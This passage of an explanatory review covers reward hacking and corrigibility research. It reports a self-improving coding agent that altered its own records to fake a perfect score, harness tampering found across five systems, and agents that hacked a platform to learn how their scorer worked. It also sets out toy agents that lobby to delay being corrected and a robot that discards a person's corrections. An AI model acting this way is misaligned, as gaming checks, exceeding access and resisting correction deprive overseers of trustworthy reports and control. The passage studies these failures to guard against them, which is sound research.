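5. It trains itself on its stored experience, which also updates its reward model and value function.

The method needs a first estimate from experience without reward hacking, the researchers' term for behaviour that raises the reward while doing worse at the intended task. In the grid environments, the agent first trained in a version where it could not cheat. The simulated robots first acted at random, because random movements were unlikely to trigger the false rewards.

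Opryshko and colleagues proved that if the score is always within ε of the behaviour's true value, the agent rejects any experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε and accepts any that would raise it by more than 2ε. Most of the grids used a discount of 0.95 and 30-step trials. With those settings, if the reward model is wrong by at most 0.01 per step and the value function by at most 0.1, ε is at most about 0.18. The agent would then reject any experience that lowers true performance by more than about 0.36. Total values in these grids can range from −20 to 20, so the guarantee is useful if the estimates are that accurate.

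### Seven tests and what they showed

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four grids and three simulated robots.

| Environment | Intended task | False source of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upwards | A cell that pays 5 points and draws the agent into moving the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a forbidden cell | No penalty for crossing when the supervisor is away |
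| Tomato Watering | Water tomatoes | A bucket that makes every tomato look watered |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Bring diamonds to a goal area | A switch that makes rocks pay 10 points |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | A hidden button that pays 50 points |
| Ant | Make a four-legged robot walk forward | A sensor fault that rewards hitting the ground hard at speed |
| HalfCheetah | Make a two-legged robot run forward | A sensor fault that rewards running with its front end low |

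The experiments compared MCVL with the same learning algorithm without screening, an oracle trained on the true reward, and an agent that stopped learning after the first stage. Each ran ten times in each environment. The unscreened agents learned to exploit the false rewards. MCVL performed about as well as the oracle in all seven environments, though its average was slightly lower in HalfCheetah. In the robot tasks, the agent that stopped learning did much worse than MCVL, so MCVL had not avoided exploiting the false rewards merely by stopping learning.

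Opryshko and colleagues also tested a simpler agent. They froze the reward model after the first stage and let the agent learn from every experience, using the frozen model's predictions as its rewards. This agent matched the oracle in five of the seven environments. It failed badly in Absent Supervisor, where nine of its ten runs ended below the oracle's worst. It also failed in Tomato Watering, but MCVL had extra help there, so the comparison was unfair. The screening step clearly made the difference only in Absent Supervisor. In the other environments, most of the protection probably came from learning a good reward model before the agent had any opportunity to exploit the reward.

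The first stage was essential. In Box Moving, MCVL without it cheated as much as the unscreened agent. Some runs avoided cheating after 100 training steps in the safe version, and all did after 300.

Comparing long-trained copies of the agent also mattered. A version that compared the agent before and after a single training step failed, because behaviour changed only once the value function had come to assign higher value to cheating, and by then it rated the change as an improvement. Giving rejected experiences a large negative reward worked less well than discarding them, because the copies then learned to avoid cheating and the test could no longer detect where a new experience would lead.

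Detection was less reliable when the world looked different from the first stage. Increasing the number of supervisors in Absent Supervisor from one to ten changed only how the environment looked, but the networks mispredicted rewards and screened updates less consistently. In early trials, short simulations favoured cheating agents that stood still over honest ones that had to cross unrewarding ground first. In Rocks and Diamonds, the copies scored the same when compared after a rock had entered the goal area, because neither could remove it. The researchers solved this by starting every comparison from the beginning of the task.

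In most of the experiments, the agent tried out its copies in the actual environment's simulator, so it could see exactly where cheating would lead without doing any harm. A real household robot couldn't do that. Opryshko and colleagues replaced the simulator with a learned model only in Box Moving, where the method still worked.

Screening also takes a lot of computation. With the usual grid settings, one check takes 10,000 training updates and 1,200 simulated steps, though the agent limits the total by checking only surprising rewards. Training with screening took 135 minutes instead of 75 for Reacher, 206 instead of 68 for Ant, and 272 instead of 65 for HalfCheetah.

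### When the first estimate is wrong

MCVL treats surprising evidence as suspect. This helps only if the agent's expectations are sound. Suppose the household robot learns its first estimate over a winter in which the resident always wants television. It learns that television is worth 0.9 and gardening 0, and assumes that these values also hold on warm days.

On the first warm day, she wants to garden. The robot turns on the television and she rates it 0. Because the robot had predicted 0.9, it trains two copies, one that learns from her rating and one that ignores it. The first copy stops turning on the television on warm days and gardens instead. The frozen estimate scores the first copy at 0 and the second at 0.9, so the robot discards her rating. If the robot gardens by chance and she rates that 0.6, it may accept the rating, since 0.6 is not enough to make it give up television. But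 the next time she rates the television 0, it will compare gardening at 0.6 with television at 0.9 and discard her rating again.

The robot is following the same procedure that succeeded in Absent Supervisor. In that case, the agent learned that crossing the forbidden cell was bad, then found no penalty for crossing it when nobody was watching, and rightly rejected the new evidence. The procedure cannot distinguish a loophole from a correction. The 2ε guarantee doesn't help either, because the robot's estimate is wrong by 0.9, so 2ε is 1.8, which is more than any afternoon can be worth. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledged that a badly calibrated first estimate can entrench bad preferences.

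The opposite mistake is also possible, because the agent doesn't examine evidence that matches its expectations. If the robot has learned that television is worth 0.9 whenever the resident says "television", then persuading her produces the rating it predicts, and it accepts the experience without checking it. Screening would score persuasion at 0.45 only if the robot's estimate tracked what she wanted that morning instead of what she said. The same difficulty arose in Tomato Watering, where MCVL resisted the bucket only because the researchers gave it a world model that tracked which tomatoes were really wet.

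The MCVL agent does not plan to stop its designers, so they can still retrain its reward model or add human ratings to its stored experience themselves. But a more capable agent that planned with its current estimate of the utility function and anticipated changes to it would have a reason to prevent them. Stronger protection against manipulation would also make the estimate harder to correct.

### Agents that protect the means of correcting them

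Researchers call an agent corrigible if it does not resist authorised people who want to change its goal or switch it off. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, studied this with a simulated car factory. Its agent gets 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, until people decide to end petrol production and press a button. After that, each petrol car loses it 2 points. The agent can give up one car in ten to lobby for an earlier or later decision. When each act of lobbying delays the button press by two steps, the uncorrected agent lobbies at every other step and the people never press the button.

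Holtman's remedy is a correction term similar to the compensation in Armstrong's indifferent agent, and in the simulations it stops the lobbying. An agent built to the earlier design could neglect the machinery that updates its goals. To avoid this, Holtman represented the reward function as part of the world the agent acts on, and proved that the agent has an incentive to protect the part that takes effect after the button is pressed. The agent therefore protects its ability to be corrected, though it remains indifferent to whether it is corrected.

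The proof assumes that the agent always has a best action that leaves its reward function intact, and that the outside world does not react to which reward function the agent has. The first assumption fails if someone offers a large enough bribe. In one simulation, the agent refused to remove its own correction term for four extra petrol cars but did so for six. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, it took about 5,000 cars to persuade the agent. The penalty would also make the agent easy to blackmail, since it would give up two cars to avert even an unlikely threat to its reward function. Because the agent plans as if the button will never be pressed, it may build a better petrol assembly line just before petrol production ends.

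*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks the agent's aims instead of compensating it. The agent has five utility functions: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. It adds them with weights that keep the task from outweighing the safety aims. The paper proves that, for a single decision, the best policy waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth. If the agent makes errors in learning these functions, the probability of a violation is at most proportional to those errors.

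The guarantee for longer tasks applies only to agents that give little weight to the future. It requires every safety margin to exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is the sum of the four safety weights plus the largest possible contribution from the task. The margin for irreversible effects is smaller than that aim's weight, which is the lowest of the four, so B is more than four times the margin. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, which excludes the household robot, whose discount factor is 0.9. Ranking truthfulness above the task would stop the robot from lying to the resident, but it could still choose true statements that change what she wants.

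*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) modifies an existing goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. The agent can freely refuse any update, so it has no reason to try to prevent one. Its new reward for an action is the value it predicts the action would have under its original goal if it refused updates, plus a small bonus, δ, if it actually accepts them. The agent maximizes only this immediate reward, but the predicted value covers the future.

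Suppose the robot is serving television, which its current utility function values at 0.9, and there is an even chance that the resident will tell it to garden instead. Hiding the control she would use to do this would lower the robot's utility by 0.05. If δ is 0.01, the robot's choices compare as follows.

| What the robot does | Value under its original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
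| Serves television and refuses correction | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Serves television and accepts correction | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Hides the control and would refuse correction | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Hides the control but would accept correction | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Under the new goal, the robot serves television until she corrects it, then does as she asks. Hudson proved that the transformation makes a goal corrigible as long as the goal does not include preserving itself as an end in itself. An agent with the transformed goal also performs as well as one with the original goal until someone first requests an update, provided that outcomes depend on what the agent does and not on which goal it has. In grid experiments, agents trained in the standard way avoided updates, while agents with the transformed goal accepted them.

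The method requires designers to give the agent the ability to refuse updates, then rely on its new goal to keep it from using that ability. Preventing updates must also lower the agent's utility at least slightly, or the agent might prevent them by chance. Because the new goal favours the same actions as the old one, it keeps the old one's other faults. If the robot originally took the resident's answers at face value, it would leave her control within reach but still persuade her to say "television".

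## Self-improving language-model agents and the programs that score them

Unlike agents trained with modification-considering value learning, most self-improving agents built on language models have no explicit estimate of value. They revise their code, prompts (the written instructions a model receives) or weights (the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts). A separate program or the model itself then scores the result.

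In the theoretical cases, an agent corrupts its reward generator because it calculates that doing so will increase its reward. A language-model agent can produce the same result without that calculation. If one of its changes happens to raise the score for the wrong reason, a procedure that selects by score will keep it just as it would keep a real improvement.

### A perfect score without the improvement

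The proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs before it rewrites its code are impractical for real systems, quite apart from the theoretical limits on verifying successors, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and two tools for running commands and editing files. Each round has three steps:

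1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code.
3. The system tests the new version on programming tasks and archives it if it can still edit code.

The language model never changes, and the agents cannot modify the procedure that picks parents and maintains the archive. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Much of this gain was probably real, because the best agent also solved 28.9 per cent of the tasks in a different benchmark, Polyglot, compared with 14.2 per cent for the original agent.

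Zhang and colleagues then gave the system a different goal, which was to prevent false tool use. When its input was very long, the language model sometimes wrote as if it had used a tool, and made up the results. The researchers ran the system for 150 rounds and used three tasks to score each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it prevented this. One agent scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another scored 2 after two modifications without solving it. Against its instructions, this agent had changed its own records so that the scoring program could no longer detect the false tool use.

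The scoring program was intact, so in Everitt and colleagues' terms the agent tampered with the inputs rather than the reward function. This happened even though the researchers had hidden the program's checks from the agents. They reported that such cases were more frequent when the agents could see the checks. The system favours high scores when it picks parents, so if both had the same number of descendants, it would be more likely to build on the false success than on the real one.

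*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that judges an agent partly by its whole line of descendants, and presents this method as a closer approximation to the original Gödel machine. The method may reward changes whose benefits appear later, but if the same program scores the descendants, a false gain that they inherit will also count in their ancestor's favour.

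### An audit of five systems

A single case does not show how common such changes are. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) searched for them in the published records of five systems. A harness is the code around a language model that runs it, gives it tools, and scores and records its results. They call a change "harness tampering" if it makes a system look better without improving its abilities, or if it breaks a rule the harness should follow. They drew on earlier studies of language models that cheat on tasks, including *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024), which they cite for cases where models modified the code that computes their reward.

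The audit classifies each case by the part of the process it affects: running a new version, evaluating it, selecting which version to keep, recording results, or passing material to later rounds. It also classifies each case by which of seven requirements the change breaks:

- Measurements must measure what they claim to measure.
- Records must match what happened.
- Calculations and decisions must follow the required procedure.
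- The agent must stay within its permitted access.
- Protected files and data must remain intact.
- Results must carry the correct source.
- Nothing required may be missing.

For example, if a change replaces a calculated accuracy with a perfect score before saving it, the change affects recording and breaks the requirement that records match what happened. The classification ignores the agent's intent and whether the change brought any benefit, so a careless programming mistake can count as tampering.

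The researchers tested several language models before choosing one as the auditor. They took real changes from three of the systems and had another language model insert pairs of edits into them. Both edits in a pair were in the same place and appeared to serve the same purpose, but only one broke a requirement. GPT 5.6 Sol found the most bad edits, at 86.7 per cent. For the audit, the researchers chose GPT 5.6 Luna, which cost about 3 per cent as much. It found 74.9 per cent of the bad edits and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless ones.

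| System | What it revises | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | The design of its agents | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | Its agents and the process that improves them | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code of its coding agents | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | The workspace in which it does research, but not its own harness | 29.6% | 0.31 |
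| AFlow | The sequence of steps its agents follow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

These rates are based on what a language-model auditor flagged, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. The auditor wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless edits in the test, and one round may contain many edits. If a round contained ten such harmless edits, and errors were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be about 48 per cent. Ordinary edits should cause fewer false alarms, because the researchers designed the harmless test edits to resemble tampering. The auditor also missed about a quarter of the bad edits, so the true rates could be higher or lower than those in the table.

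The breakdown by type is even less reliable. On the test edits, Luna both located the tampering and named the right part of the process only 40.2 per cent of the time, and both located it and named the broken requirement 46.0 per cent of the time. In HyperAgents, 59 per cent of the findings concerned evaluation, while in ADAS and ScientistOne the largest share concerned running new versions.

Wang and colleagues also traced the ancestors of the best agent in each run to see whether tampering persisted. These best agents carried an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Some findings dated from the first ten rounds and remained after 80 to 100. In AFlow, which ran for 20 rounds or fewer, the average was 0.3, and several of the final agents had none. The published records of ADAS were too incomplete to reconstruct its agents' ancestry.

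Tampering could persist in these agents without having helped them win. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's average rate, three successive modifications would introduce about 3.5 findings, which would accumulate unless removed. To show that tampering helped, researchers would have to compare how often lines of agents with and without it produced the best agent.

The audit is compatible with the report by Zhang and colleagues, who found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the Darwin Gödel Machine. In the audit, an inaccurate record or a missing component counts as tampering whether or not it is malicious. A user who relies on the score has reason to worry about faults of either kind, malicious or not.

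Agents can also target a scorer outside any self-improvement procedure. OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a July evaluation, and the evaluation organisation METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents seemed to have hacked the platform mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

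None of this research tests the conditions proposed for value learners. For example, researchers testing whether a learning process is riggable would have to compare what the agent would conclude about its goal under different policies. The coding agents don't draw conclusions about their goal, because their designers fixed the score in advance. The evidence does support the more basic concern that a system can raise its score by changing what the scoring program receives, and that the change may survive many rounds of selection.

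### Rewarding the majority answer

Some language models provide their own reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a mathematics model write 32 answers to each problem, then trained it to give the most common answer more often. This requires no answer key, and it can work because a model's common answers are more likely to be right than its rare ones.

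At first, the method worked about as well as training on the correct answers. On two of the three training sets, its peak scores on separate test problems matched those from training on the correct answers. On the third and hardest set, with about 17,000 problems, performance peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply. The model's reward jumped at about the same time because the model had begun to produce essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem, which guarantees perfect agreement.

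This fits the definition of a corrupted reward generator, since training raised the reward by changing the model that produces it. The model did not have to plan anything, because each update made the majority answer more common, which made the next vote more one-sided.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out this effect for a single problem. Let p be the probability that the model gives its majority answer. If training continued to its optimum while the result of the vote stayed fixed, the new probability would be

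p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Here β measures how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. Suppose a language model controls the household robot, and when asked what the resident wants, it answers "television" 60 per cent of the time. With β = 1, and enough answers in each vote for television to win, three rounds of training raise this to about 80, 92 and then 97 per cent. The robot has not spoken to the resident during this training, so if she wants to garden, it has become almost certain of a wrong answer.

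Each step of real training moves only part of the way, but in the same direction. If the frequency of the model's answers represents the weight it gives each wish, Bayes' theorem rules out such a predictable rise in certainty.

He and colleagues trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confidence. In 22 cases, training strengthened whatever answer the model already preferred, right or wrong. In the other three, it changed whether the preferred answer was correct. They also compared five rewards based on agreement or confidence during training on a large set of problems. All five improved performance at first and later reduced it, but in different ways. For example, one favoured very short answers, and two others led to repetitive text. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

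### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

When He and colleagues trained for 600 steps, performance remained stable with 128 problems or fewer but collapsed with 512 or more. In one test, they trained on 32 problems for which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became more confident in those wrong answers, yet it improved on other mathematics problems.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposed an explanation. Some of a model's parameters affect mainly one problem, while others push the answers to many problems in the same direction, such as towards a favourite number. With N problems, each supplies only 1/N of the training signal, so the model's preference for a particular answer to any one problem strengthens slowly. The shared parameters receive the signal from every problem, so a small shared bias can grow at a rate that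 does not depend on N. The model keeps different answers for different problems if its preferences on individual problems become firm first, but gives the same answer to every problem if the shared bias grows strong before then.

In a simplified model with two possible answers to each problem, Ding estimated the critical number of problems as

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F* / F(a)])

- δ is the size of the initial random bias.
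- λ is the strength of the shared influence.
- F(a) is how quickly a problem with initial confidence a moves towards its majority answer.
- F* is the highest value that this speed can take.

With three votes per problem, the speed is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of the majority answer. It peaks at about 0.096. If p starts at 0.6, the initial speed is 0.048, and the critical number is about 660 problems when δ is 0.01 and λ is 0.1. Doubling λ to 0.2 reduces it to about 165. But if every problem starts with p above about 0.79, a small shared bias shrinks from the start, and the simplified model predicts no collapse for any number of problems.

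Ding tested the idea on a small language-model-style network. Removing the shared influence prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back, which is good evidence that the mechanism is real. The theory was much less useful for forecasting individual runs. Predictions from the network's initial state could rank runs by risk, but they were right no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse.

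### Delaying the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training in time. Shafayat and colleagues found that performance on several test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so they could tell when to stop by using known answers to 1 per cent of the training problems. This works well, but it requires some known answers, which self-training was supposed to make unnecessary.

They also tried keeping the original model's majority answers fixed throughout, which made training much more stable and achieved comparable performance. *Co-rewarding* (2025) likewise attributes more stable training partly to separating the reward from the model being trained. The learning model cannot corrupt fixed answers, but, as with Hibbard's fixed judges, it also cannot correct their mistakes.

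A third option is to train on easier problems. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of their hardest training set, and the model did not collapse during three passes through those problems. They could identify easy problems without an answer key by choosing those on which the original model's answers agreed most often. Training on easier problems delays collapse by making the vote more reliable, so it offers little help with problems the model cannot yet solve.

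Other researchers reward variety. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses how strong such a reward must be. In one version, training pulls the model with strength c towards giving every possible answer equally often. With ten possible answers, the model settles on one dominant answer if c is below 0.1, apart from exceptional starting points. If c is above about 0.28, it ends up giving all ten equally often. Between those values, the result depends on where it starts.

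Keeping answers varied can stop a correct minority answer from disappearing, but it does not identify that answer as correct. Hwang and Hwang proved that a method that treats all answers alike preserves their order, so it can't turn a wrong majority into a right one. In their experiment on 500 mathematics problems, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and raised the chance that at least one of 32 answers was right, but it lowered the accuracy of single answers. Ding found that a bonus for varied answers across a batch of problems suppressed one form of shared bias in the small network, but another form replaced it and accuracy still suffered.

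He and colleagues saw more promise in tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find. They trained models to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that reaches a target, and had each model check its own solutions. Around step 200, the reward became less accurate as the model found answers that exploited its own checking. The reward's accuracy then recovered, and the model's true performance kept rising throughout. Self-checking worked much better than a reward for confidence. For one small model, the method worked with both of the checking prompts they tried only when they started from a version already trained to follow instructions.

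They expected programs that run code or check formal proofs to be better still, because such a program does not become less reliable as the model changes. This is an advantage over majority voting, but the false perfect score in the Darwin Gödel Machine came from a scoring program that had not changed, so designers also have to protect the records the program reads.
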